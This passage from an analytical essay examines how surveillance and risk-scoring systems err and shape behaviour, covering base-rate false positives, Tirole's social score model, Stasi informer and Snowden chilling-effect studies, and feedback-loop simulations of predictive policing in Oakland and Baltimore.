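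The department's ratio compared how bad the two kinds of error are, which does not directly determine how many of each there should be. The model's builders thought they had applied the ratio properly because the model made about ten false positives for every false negative. But only about 6% of the people it flagged were real cases, which is below the department's own threshold. For the model to break even, a murder would have to be about 15 times as bad as needless imprisonment. Seed suspects that 10 was too low, but does not propose letting everyone go free.

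Police in Durham, in north-east England, worked with Cambridge researchers on HART, a tool that sorts suspects into high, moderate and low risk of reoffending. The force's head of criminal justice thought the worst error was to forecast low risk for someone who turned out to be high-risk, and the University of Cambridge describes the tool as 98% accurate at avoiding that error. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports a test on just under 15,000 custody events, in which HART was right 62.8% of the time overall and 52.7% of the time for people who turned out to be high-risk. The 98% and 52.7% figures are compatible because HART could forecast moderate risk for the other high-risk people. Suspects in the moderate group could enter a programme that spared them prosecution, so a wrong forecast of high risk could deprive someone of that chance.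 Oswald and colleagues ask police forces to consider how they would justify leaning towards false positives in this way.

### Rare events

When real cases are rare, most of an ordinary test's flags will be wrong, even with a well-chosen threshold. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a 99% accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it catches 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else, it will probably find all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are real threats, is about 0.1%.

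The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains that how often a screening test makes each kind of error depends on its accuracy, its threshold and the base rate. European governments now have to deal with such errors when they screen air passengers' booking records for terrorists and serious criminals. The system's real accuracy is secret, but Wernick and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, cite an estimate that it would produce 500,000 false positives a year even if it were 99.9% accurate. EU law requires a person to check every match before the police act on it, but Wernick and colleagues object that neither the law nor the EU's highest court addresses the number of false positives.

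A test's likelihood ratio is the chance that it flags a real case divided by the chance that it flags an innocent one. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds that a flag is right, which makes it easier to see how good a test would need to be. In the scan of a million people, the odds start at about 1 in 100,000 and the ratio is 99, so the odds after a flag are still only about 1 in 1,000.

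*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this to tools that help American judges decide whom to detain before trial. In a typical area, about 3% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony. For a high-risk flag to be right half the time, the tool would need a likelihood ratio of about 32, and current tools reach roughly 2 to 6. Rescaling the scores does not help, because the same people would still have the highest scores. The limit is much less severe for common outcomes. In one Florida county, where 17.3% of defendants in the data reoffended violently, a tool called COMPAS had a ratio of only 4.3, but 47% of its high-risk flags were right. At a base rate of 3%, 12% of its flags would be right.

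Good's proof shows that more data about each person cannot hurt an agency that uses it as well as possible. But many systems use data crudely, by counting matches, and more data can then produce more false alarms. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that tracks 1,000 indicators, such as visits to suspicious places. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. If the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches, it will flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. If the agency doubles the number of indicators and keeps the threshold at 15, it will flag about 83,000.

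Pollanen concludes that such systems eventually fail as data accumulate, but this assumes that agencies keep their thresholds fixed. An agency could raise its threshold from 15 matches to 24, which would reduce the false alarms from 83,000 to about 120. It would then miss real cases with fewer than 24 matches.

Uneven monitoring causes a problem that is harder to correct. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, the flags they get there may be less reliable. Pollanen's *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* gives an example, with illustrative numbers, of a tool that counts ten risk markers, such as past arrests. Two groups offend at the same rate of 3%, and the tool flags 62% of those who would offend in each. Among people who would not offend, each marker appears in 15% of records in the lightly policed group and 35% in the heavily policed one. As a result, 64% of the people flagged in the lightly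 policed group would offend, compared with 11% in the heavily policed group. The gap narrows a little if heavy policing also adds markers to the records of real offenders.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that authoritarian governments face what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A security service that sets its threshold low punishes innocent people and provokes a backlash, while one that sets it high misses real opponents. Rulers may swing between the two, as they think China did with its covid controls. They argue that better AI cannot remove the dilemma, because real opponents are rare, people adapt to surveillance, and officials distort the data.

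They write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." The arithmetic is correct for a given error rate, but better AI could lower that rate. If the false positive rate were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100, a scan of a million people would produce about ten false flags alongside the ten real threats, few enough for a small team to check by hand.

That would be a thousandfold improvement, and the tools in Pollanen's study fall far short of it. For comparison, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) estimates that false positive rates in detecting network intrusions fell about tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data grew by much more, so the number of false alarms would have gone up. But AI has improved a great deal since 2022, and an agency could combine several weaker tests instead of relying on one that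 good. If three tests in a row each had a false positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, the first would leave 10,000 false flags, the second 100 and the third about 1. In practice the errors would overlap, because all three tests might flag someone with unusual but innocent habits.

Some uncertainty would remain however much prediction improved, because a person who joins a protest next month may not have thought of it yet. But the case that the dilemma is permanent depends more on adaptation and bad data than on rarity, which isn't enough to establish it alone.

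Some evidence suggests that adaptation matters. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested censorship AI on 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, using a real company's model to score how politically sensitive they were. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang finds that accuracy falls as repression increases, especially in political crises. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that citizens who censor themselves leave the AI with too few examples of dissent to learn from, and that adding more posts of the same kind barely helps.

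Yang's experiment also found that Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people had written more freely, significantly improved the model. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, considers these posts only partly useful because people on Chinese platforms use coded language that seldom appears abroad. Censors and citizens can each adapt to the other, and citizens may not stay ahead. The experiment also tested only how well the model recognized forbidden speech, which is easier than predicting who will become a threat.

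Distorted data would be harder for better AI to overcome. Local officials have reason to hide incidents when Beijing demands stability and to exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell the systems may overstate their accuracy. A model trained on such records would partly reproduce what officials wanted their superiors to believe. Even if its false positive rate were 1 in 100,000 when tested against the official list of threats, it could still be wrong about who is dangerous, because the list is wrong. A central government can partly bypass local officials by collecting data directly from phones and cameras, but those data aren't labelled to show who is a threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain why officials would distort the records but don't measure how much they do.

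The dilemma also exists only if false positives hurt the ruler. In the invented town, the agency that felt 1 of the 20 points easily chose between the two errors and flagged ten times as many people. Backlash can make a government feel more of the harm, but people rarely protest against flags they don't know about. A system that predicts badly may also be useful for other purposes. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, studied a commercial Chinese censorship system whose decisions differed notably from those of human censors, and concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale.

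### Better scores and cheaper checks

Better AI could reduce the number of people an agency flags. Suppose a new model splits the invented town's 9,000 people at 5% risk into 1,000 at 41% and 8,000 at 0.5%. The agency with a 1% threshold now flags 2,000 people instead of 10,000, and its false flags fall from 9,350 to 1,390. The agency with a 17% threshold flags the same 2,000 people, up from 1,000, because the new model puts another 1,000 above its threshold. The agency with a 0.1% threshold still flags everyone.

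AI also lowers the cost of checking a case before acting on it, which makes it worthwhile to review more people. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) adds the option of an error-free manual review at a fixed cost. The agency should then take no action on the lowest scores, act directly on the highest and review those in between. A review is better than doing nothing when the risk exceeds the cost of the review divided by the cost of a miss. In the invented town, with costs of 20 and 99, a review that costs 10 points is worthwhile only for the 1,000 people at highest risk. At 1 point it is worthwhile for 10,000 people, and at 0.1 points for all 100,000.

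This agency counts the full 20 points for each needless intervention, but it still examines the whole town when reviews take few resources. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect human checks to create a backlog that slows surveillance, and AI that reads files would shorten the backlog. The calculation leaves out any harm from the review itself. If each review harmed the person whose records were examined by 1 point, the agency should go back to reviewing 10,000 people.

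The public may not press an agency to count that harm. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and estimated that they would accept a false positive rate of 14.7% in air passenger screening, or about one innocent traveller in seven. Finns trust their police more than most people do, so the figure may be lower elsewhere.

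## How monitoring makes people behave alike

Variance suppression, the narrowing of a population's range of behaviour, can happen in two ways. An agency may push people towards uniformity because its leaders cannot risk a bad year, or people who think they may be watched may conform before anyone asks them to. Models support both ideas. The best-known measurements, from East Germany and Wikipedia, suggest that watched people become more withdrawn and cautious, which is similar to conformity but not quite the same.

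### The fear of a bad year

Suppose the head of a children's department must choose between two policies. Under policy A, serious harm averages 100 cases a year, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 30. Under policy B, it averages 105 cases, with a standard deviation of 5. Ministers dismiss the head after any year with more than 130 cases. If the yearly totals follow a bell curve, there are more than 130 cases in about 16% of years under policy A, and in about one year in 3.5 million under policy B. A head who wants to keep the job picks B, although it means five more cases in an average year.

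To compare the policies, the head only needs to know how many standard deviations lie between each policy's average harm and the dismissal line. If the steady policy has a standard deviation of 5, the head would prefer it to A until its average harm reached 125. But this preference depends on where ministers draw the line. At 106, the two policies would be equally risky for the head, and below 106 the head would choose A, because the head could then keep the job only in an unusually good year. So overseers make an agency cautious when they tolerate ordinary results and punish disasters, and they encourage it to gamble when they set a target it can hardly ever meet.

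The public might also prefer B. If foster homes run out at 120 cases, each case beyond that does more damage than the earlier ones, so a steady 105 cases a year could be better than an average of 100 with some terrible years.

Yearly totals of harm can stay steady even when people behave differently. If 10,000 households each had a separate 1% chance of serious harm, the yearly total would average 100 with a standard deviation of only about 10, because good and bad luck would mostly cancel out. For the standard deviation to reach 30, something has to affect many households at once, such as a recession or a new drug. Uniformity can add to this shared risk. If the department steers every family to the same approved childminding company, one failure at that company affects all of them. The department therefore has a reason to want predictable families, but making them alike is only one way to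 achieve that and is sometimes a bad way.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a more general reason why a regulator might want less variety, which he measured by counting distinct states. Suppose a regulator faces D possible disturbances and has R possible responses, and that under any single response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. The law of requisite variety then holds that the number of distinct outcomes is at least D divided by R.

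A department that faces 12 kinds of family crisis with only 3 kinds of response will see at least 4 different outcomes, however well it matches responses to crises. If it wants only one outcome, a safe child, it needs either 12 responses or families that produce only 3 kinds of crisis. The second option is variance suppression. AI could make either option easier. For example, software that helps staff tailor their support to each family adds responses, which lets the department cope with more unusual families.

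Ashby's law has several weaknesses as a description of society. Its main condition often fails, because one response can work for very different people, as a vaccine does. The law also counts all states, whether or not they do harm, so a town with forty religions has more variety than a town with one, but not necessarily more child abuse. Parents, grandparents and neighbours are regulators too, as well as the department, and they deal with most crises before any official hears of them. They also help decide what counts as a good outcome, whereas a disturbance in Ashby's scheme has no such role. The law explains why an overstretched agency might find it convenient for people to be alike, but it doesn't prove that an agency needs them to be.

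### The panopticon

People may also conform without any pressure from the agency. The usual image for this is the panopticon, a circular prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century and Michel Foucault later used as a metaphor for modern power. The cells surround a watchtower. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) explains that a bright light on the tower stops the prisoners from seeing the guard, so they never know whether anyone is watching.

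One guard can deter many prisoners if they don't know when they are being watched. Suppose a prisoner gains 1 point by breaking a rule and loses 200 if the guard sees it. If the guard looks into one of 100 cells at random, the expected loss from breaking a rule is 2 points, which is more than the gain, so every prisoner is deterred at every moment. If the prisoners could see where the guard was looking, the guard would deter only the one in that cell.

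Monitoring may make people behave alike even if nobody is punished. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that someone who is unsure whether the authorities record unusual behaviour "will try not to attract attention by such behaviour". *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) applies this argument to companies that track people online, although these companies threaten nobody. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful activities because they fear what might follow.

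These effects depend on people believing that someone may be watching. A secret system changes nobody's behaviour until people learn of it, and a fake camera can work as well as a real one. Consistent with this, *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* reports that the evidence does not settle whether software that watches students during online exams prevents cheating by more than a placebo effect.

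More surveillance can affect people differently. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models a person who wants to dissent to some degree and has to consider the authorities' surveillance, tolerance and severity of punishment. When surveillance is perfect, the person's choice no longer depends on how much they want to dissent. Those who are bold enough defy the authorities, and everyone else censors themselves completely. Such a population would be more divided than before, with most people behaving alike and a few behaving very differently.

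### Tirole's model of a social score

In a prison, the guards do the punishing. Tirole, in *Digital Dystopia* (2021), asks how a government could get citizens to do it for one another, by publishing a score that mixes their ordinary good conduct with their political obedience. Each person makes two choices. One is whether to behave well towards others (a = 1) or not (a = 0), and the other is whether to toe the government's line (b = 1) or not (b = 0). The person's payoff is

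(v × e − c) × a − θ × b + reputation.

Here e is the benefit of good conduct to other people, c is its cost to the person, v is how much the person cares about others on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ is how much the person dislikes conforming. Reputation is other people's estimate of v, multiplied by how much the person cares about that estimate. Other people want to know whether someone is kind or reliable and do not care about that person's politics. Friends and neighbours can see a directly, but strangers have only the score.

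This example applies Tirole's formulas to invented numbers for a society of strangers. The values of e, c and the weight on reputation are all 1, v is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and toeing the line lowers everyone's payoff by 0.2. With no score, good conduct earns no reputation and nobody behaves well. If the government publishes a score for conduct alone, everyone with v above 0.5 behaves well. Others then infer that v averages 0.75 among people with a good score and 0.25 among people with a bad one. This gap of 0.5 is just enough to make good conduct worthwhile for someone whose v is 0.5.

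Now the government combines the two choices, giving a good score only to people who both behave well and conform. The gap in reputation is still 0.5, but a good score takes 0.2 more to earn, so the cut-off rises to 0.7.

| What the government publishes | Behave well | Toe the line | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Score for conduct alone | 50% | 0% | 0.88 |
| Bundled score | 30% | 30% | 0.70 |

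Bundling makes more people obey but fewer behave well. The people between 0.5 and 0.7 behaved well before bundling but no longer do, because they are unwilling to obey politically in return for a good score. A government that cares only about its citizens' welfare would not bundle. In this example, a government starts to bundle when it values each additional obedient citizen at 0.6 points or more. Everyone would prefer a score for conduct alone, but everyone is still better off with the bundled score than with none. Tirole expects governments to present such a score as a way of building trust among strangers, which would be true here but would omit that the score also rewards political obedience.

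The scheme can fail for several reasons:

- Where people mostly deal with friends, relatives and neighbours, they already know who behaves well and have no use for the score. Nobody then has a reason to toe the line for it.
- A private company with the same data could publish a score for conduct alone. People would use that one, so the government has to keep competitors out.
- If officials decide scores in secret, they will be tempted to mark down opponents whatever their conduct. The score then reveals nothing about conduct and people ignore it. Bundling therefore needs a published formula, even though the panopticon relies on uncertainty.
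- If many people refuse to toe the line on principle, a bad score becomes a good excuse. Suppose half the population would never comply. In the example, the share of the other half who earn a good score then falls from 30% to 23%.

Tirole next adds guilt by association. The government maps who spends time with whom, and anyone who associates with a dissenter loses the good score. "Model citizens", who behave well and conform, now shun dissenters to protect their own scores. Another group emerges, the "compliers", who never earn a good score but conform so that model citizens won't shun them. The outcome can depend on what people expect of one another. Under the same conditions, there may be one equilibrium in which everybody complies and another in which everybody dissents, because people lose more by shunning dissenters when dissenters are the majority. Close ties protect people from this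 scheme too, but less reliably. In a society with both close and distant ties, model citizens may drop even their dissenting friends.

Tirole calls the paper an exercise in "(social) science fiction" and does not argue that data integration has led to such results on a large scale. In the model, the government bundles deliberately. An ordinary children's department keeps its scores confidential, so they cannot affect anyone's standing with strangers. But Tirole finds that bundling works in much the same way when the score brings material penalties, such as higher prices. A confidential score can also affect a family through the services or visits it receives. The model also applies to a democratic majority that wants a minority to give up its way of life.

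An earlier draft of *Digital Dystopia* (Tirole, 2020) finds that when a score covers only some kinds of behaviour in private life, people behave better in those and worse in the rest. Extending the score to more areas reduces good conduct in both the scored and unscored ones. An agency that measured only scored behaviour could mistake the shift for progress.

### Informers in East Germany

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, used the Stasi's records to count the active informers in each county. Counties averaged 38 informers per 10,000 residents, with a range of 12 to 103.

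The Stasi may have sent more informers to counties that were already different, so a simple comparison of counties could be misleading. Each Stasi district office decided how heavily to use informers, while the central government made nearly all other policy. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. They used the density of informers in the rest of each county's district to isolate the part of the county's own density that came from the district office's general approach. They then followed people who had lived in those counties in 1989, using a survey that continued after reunification.

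An increase of one standard deviation, or roughly 14 more informers per 10,000 residents, had these effects:

| Outcome after reunification | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Political engagement | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points less likely |
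| Time in unemployment | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Monthly income | €84 lower |

The effects on political interest and engagement appeared immediately after reunification, which suggests that the damage occurred under the old regime rather than through later revelations about it. Most effects were smaller among people born in 1974 or later, who had spent only part of their childhood under surveillance. In the final 2021 version of their paper, Lichter and colleagues again report lasting losses of trust in other people and in institutions.

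The results depend heavily on the border comparison. Across all counties, those with more informers had slightly more trust, and they had less only when compared with their neighbours. There is good reason to believe the border result, because the paired counties did not differ significantly in any characteristic that Lichter and colleagues checked, including voter turnout and unemployment before the war. But there were only 14 districts, and the effect on self-employment becomes uncertain under tests that account for this small number.

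None of these outcomes measures conformity directly. People who stop voting and avoid strangers have withdrawn, but they haven't necessarily become more alike. Self-employment is a closer measure, because starting a business is an unusual choice. Patents are also closer. *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), the first version of the study, found fewer patents per person where there had been more informers, but patents are not among the main outcomes of the 2019 version. The Stasi also worked through people's friends, so some of the lost trust may reflect betrayal, and cameras and databases might not do the same damage. But the study could easily understate the total effect of surveillance, because it compares places that were watched more with places that were watched less, in a country where the Stasi watched everyone.

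### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, that revealed an internet surveillance programme called PRISM. Public awareness of the surveillance changed suddenly that month, though the surveillance itself did not. The legal scholar Jon Penney used this change in awareness in a 2016 study of whether people became less willing to read about terrorism.

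Penney counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all. The articles matched a US government list of terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, and measures the gap between them. Views dropped immediately by more than 30%. The drop was just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which had huge spikes in traffic because of two wars in Gaza. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% in the same month, so a chilling effect could explain the remaining 10 percentage points or so.

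The comparison with less sensitive articles supports this. Traffic to the 30 terrorism articles that raised the most privacy concerns fell about 25%, after a standard correction for the similarity between one month's traffic and the next. With the same correction, traffic to articles on domestic security agencies fell 7%. Traffic to articles on infrastructure fell 2% without the correction. Neither of the smaller drops was statistically significant.

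Penney also suggests that the effect lasted, because views of the terrorism articles had been rising before June 2013 and then fell month after month. This claim is less convincing, because the change of trend appears only when the Hamas article is left out. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) also points out that the study counted only desktop views while readers were moving to mobile phones. Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms, so they cannot rule out this shift as the cause of the fall. Earlier research was also mixed. Penney cites a study by Marthews and Tucker that found a 5% fall in sensitive Google searches, and one by Preibusch in which changes in behaviour after the disclosures "faded quickly".

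Still, a sudden drop is evidence that knowing about surveillance can narrow what people read, even when the reading is legal and nobody has been punished for it. But the effect was limited, since about nine in ten of the views expected after accounting for the general fall in traffic still took place.

*Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) found similar caution on a smaller scale among people who share an AI chatbot account and can see one another's conversations. Users softened their tone and left out sensitive details in case someone else read the conversation. The observers were people they knew, not the state, so the study is weak evidence about agencies. But people now ask chatbots questions they might once have kept to themselves, and they could be just as cautious if they thought officials had access.

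### Conformity that does good

Harm-reducing agencies exist to bring about some conformity. Police who test drivers' breath at random want everyone to drive sober, and nothing valuable is lost if everyone does. Tirole notes that social scoring has led to slower and more careful driving in some Chinese cities. Evidence that monitoring makes people behave alike therefore doesn't by itself show that monitoring does harm.

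The more an agency relies on things that merely predict harm, rather than measuring the harmful act itself, the more it is likely to produce conformity that prevents no harm. A breath test measures drunkenness, which is itself dangerous, so drivers can satisfy the police by staying sober. But a risk score for child abuse may count house moves, which are mostly harmless. Parents who put off a move to lower their score give up something of value without making their child any safer.

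Even a rule against a specific act can suppress something valuable if the rule is wrong. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) argues that same-sex relationships and marijuana became acceptable because people could experiment with them while they were still illegal. With perfect enforcement, the public might never have seen that its moral views could change. This argument rests on historical examples rather than measurement, and strict enforcement can also have the opposite effect, by turning the public against a law it had ignored when the police rarely enforced it. But no agency would notice the loss the article describes, because its figures would show only that fewer people were breaking the rules.

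Self-censorship is hard to measure for a similar reason. A message that nobody sends leaves no record, and people who are afraid to speak may also be afraid to admit it to a researcher. Surveys can also overstate self-censorship, because people who say they would avoid a topic if the government were watching may read about it anyway.

A list experiment can estimate how many people hold a view that some of them would hide if asked directly. Researchers show half the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, then ask each person only how many they agree with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has admitted it. If only 40% admit it when asked directly, about 20% of people are hiding their view. The method cannot detect people who never formed a view because they avoided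 reading about the subject.

### Feigned compliance

When people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure, the economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that preference falsification can keep an unpopular government in place for years and then allow it to collapse almost overnight.

Suppose ten citizens all dislike their government. The first will protest alone. The second and third will each join only if at least two others are already protesting. The fourth needs three others, the fifth needs four, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Only the first citizen protests. But if the second becomes slightly braver and needs only one other, the second joins the first, then the third joins them, then the fourth, and soon all ten are protesting. Both cases start with one protester, so nobody could have told them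 apart beforehand by counting how people behaved in public.

East Germany, one of Kuran's main examples, had one of the densest networks of informers in history, yet its government fell within months in 1989. Informers can report private conversations, but they cannot easily report what people keep to themselves, and surveillance gives people a reason to keep more to themselves. Tirole similarly warns that a person evaluated by a social score "fakes opinions or shuns others". Dragu and Lupu's silenced society, in which the ruler can no longer tell how much support he has, is an extreme case.

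Feigned conformity may become real over time. Kuran argues that when people stop voicing an opinion in public, others no longer hear the reasons for it, and a later generation may not think of it at all. If that happens, private opinions also become less varied, and the ruler's picture of them becomes more accurate.

A children's department can be misled in the same way, even when politics plays no part. Parents with something to hide have the strongest reason to keep their children's scores low. The scores bunch together, and the number of recorded cases settles near 105 a year with a standard deviation of 5. The department's head believes policy B is working, but the true number of harmed children still varies as much as it did under policy A.

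## Simulations of feedback loops in predictive policing

Police officers record more crime in the places they patrol, and software that plans the next patrols from those records may send them back to the same places. In this feedback loop, an agency's own actions shape the data that guide its next actions, so the agency can mislead itself. Simulations show that such a loop can arise and that its strength depends on how the police collect and use their records. The simulations are much weaker evidence that a police force will expand, because they fix the number of patrols in advance.

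### From incident records to patrol maps

PredPol, an American company that later renamed itself Geolitica, sold the best-known software for predicting where crime will happen. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, explains its published method. The software divides a city into a grid of small cells and calculates an expected crime rate for each cell from the type, place and time of past crimes. The formula comes from models of earthquake aftershocks:

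rate today = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the cell, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime).

Here μ is the cell's usual daily rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly this effect fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, a burglary yesterday in a cell with a usual rate of 0.05 burglaries a day raises its rate today to about 0.068. The cell now ranks above one with a usual rate of 0.06 and no recent burglary, and it stays above it for six days. Officers patrol the cells with the highest rates, and the incidents they record go into the next day's calculation.

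Ordinary hot-spot policing is simpler. Analysts map where recent crimes cluster and send officers there, without modelling how one crime leads to another.

Both methods predict where the police will record crime, which may differ from where crime happens. Isaac cites research on New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their strategy. Recorded crime can also fall when people stop calling the police. After police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, residents of minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls than researchers estimate they would have made otherwise.

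### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to one police officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. The model then works as follows:

1. The urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, one for each recorded incident.
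2. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to that district and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball for that district. If not, it stays the same.

Suppose a patrol finds a crime on half of the days it spends in either district. Over the next 100 days, the officer will on average spend 60 days in A and find 30 crimes, and spend 40 days in B and find 20. The record is now 90 to 60, so District A still has 60% of the incidents, but its lead has grown from 20 to 30. An analyst looking only at the new incidents would find the same ratio of 3 to 2 and might take it as confirmation, although it only reflects where the officer went.

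The expected share stays at 60% however long this continues, so the model never learns that the districts are alike. In any single run, chance moves the share before it settles, usually between 50% and 69%. Chance matters more when the starting record is short. If that record had been 6 to 4, district B would end up with more than half of the patrols about a quarter of the time.

If crime is equal in the two districts, the original error persists but does not tend to grow. It would grow if the force always sent the officer to the district with the longer record, which is closer to how software that flags only the top cells works. District A would get all 100 days, and the record would become 110 to 40, or 73% for A. After another 100 days it would be 160 to 40.

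Ensign and colleagues prove that the random draw also eventually sends all patrols to one district if crime rates differ at all. If patrols find crime on 10% of days in district A and 11% in district B, B should get about 52% of the patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them.

The model can take an extremely long time to reach its long-run outcome, however. Starting from 60 to 40, its average path takes about 65,000 days of patrol before B draws level. By the time B had 90% of the patrols, the urn would hold about 120 trillion incidents. The loop is much faster when the gap in crime is wider and old records expire. In a simulation using estimates of daily drug use in two parts of Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. The busier area should have had 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 days the simulated force was sending nearly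 all of them there.

### Reported crimes and a correction

In the simulations described so far, every new incident has come from a patrol. Ensign and colleagues call these discovered incidents, as opposed to reported incidents, which the public tells the police about. Reports can come from a district that no officer has visited, so they weaken the feedback loop.

In the example with equal crime, suppose residents of each district report 50 crimes during the 100 days. The record becomes 140 to 110, and A's share falls from 60% to 56%. As more reports arrive, the share moves towards the correct 50%. Where crime rates differ, some error remains. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the formula in the paper implies that the busier Oakland area's share of patrols would settle at about 60%. The correct share is 56.7%, so this error is far smaller than that of sending every patrol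 there.

This improvement depends on residents of both districts reporting crime at the same rate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Akpinar and colleagues that simulated crime in Bogotá using only reports from victims. Districts where victims reported less got fewer predicted hot spots than their crime warranted. Leaving out the crimes that patrols discover therefore removes one source of error, but differences in reporting rates can still skew the predictions.

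Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that requires no knowledge of the true crime rates. Police should discard a larger share of the incidents they discover in districts they were more likely to visit. In the example, the officer went to A 60% of the time, so the force discards 60% of the 30 crimes found there and keeps 12. It discards 40% of the 20 found in B and also keeps 12. The record becomes 72 to 52, and A's share falls to 58%. Repeating the process moves A's share towards 50%.

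Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's published algorithm, with 300 simulated years for each comparison. The uncorrected predictions varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right ratio. Adding the correction made them fluctuate around the right ratio, though they remained noisy. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if patrols find crime more easily in one district than another. A police force would also have to record which incidents its patrols discovered and leave most of the discoveries from its busiest district out of the forecast.

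### Drug policing in Oakland

The urn shows how a loop could work in abstract districts. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied PredPol's algorithm to real police records of drug crime in Oakland. To find out where the records were misleading, they also estimated how many people in each part of the city used illegal drugs, without relying on police data. They based this estimate on a 2011 national health survey and an artificial population with the same make-up as the city's.

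On the maps, estimated drug use was spread across the city, roughly in line with population, but police records were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and few were white. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The algorithm then generated a prediction for every day of 2011. Lum and Isaac calculated that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, even though estimated drug use was about the same in every racial group.

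This first test shows that an algorithm trained on skewed records gives skewed predictions, but it doesn't include a feedback loop. For the second test, Lum and Isaac assumed that the police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the predicted crime rate in the targeted cells rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

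Critics objected to the choice of drug crime, because PredPol said it did not predict drug offences. Lum and Isaac reply in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that they chose it because they could compare police records with a health survey. The FAQs come from HRDAG, the human rights research group where they worked. Isaac also cites emails in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict for San Francisco. Another objection is that the survey method places drug use at people's homes, though people also use drugs elsewhere. This affects the maps and the racial comparison, but not the feedback loop, which would appear even if the original police records were perfectly representative.

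The 20% figure is a bigger weakness. Lum and Isaac chose it to see what would happen, without measuring how much extra crime patrols find. The Markup (2021) points out that the study used none of PredPol's actual predictions. The study is good evidence about the algorithm and Oakland's records, but field trials are needed to show how real officers respond to a map.

### Baltimore

The Oakland study also had no alternative to compare with the algorithm. Police forces without prediction software still have to send their officers somewhere, and often use hot-spot maps made from the same records. Semsar and colleagues therefore compared the two approaches in Baltimore, whose police began using predictive tools around 2018. They started with 207,447 crime records and simulated 300 days from 1 January 2019, using three methods:

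- PredPol's published algorithm, with all the earlier records from 2018 onwards.
- A hot-spot map based on the past month, which is closest to ordinary practice.
- A hot-spot map based on a longer history, starting with the same year of records as PredPol.

They ran each method 20 times in each of eight settings. The settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and whether the records included reports from the public. In settings with public reports, each crime had a 40% chance of being reported. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers would detect 75% of the crimes there on average. Detected and reported crimes then determined the next day's patrols.

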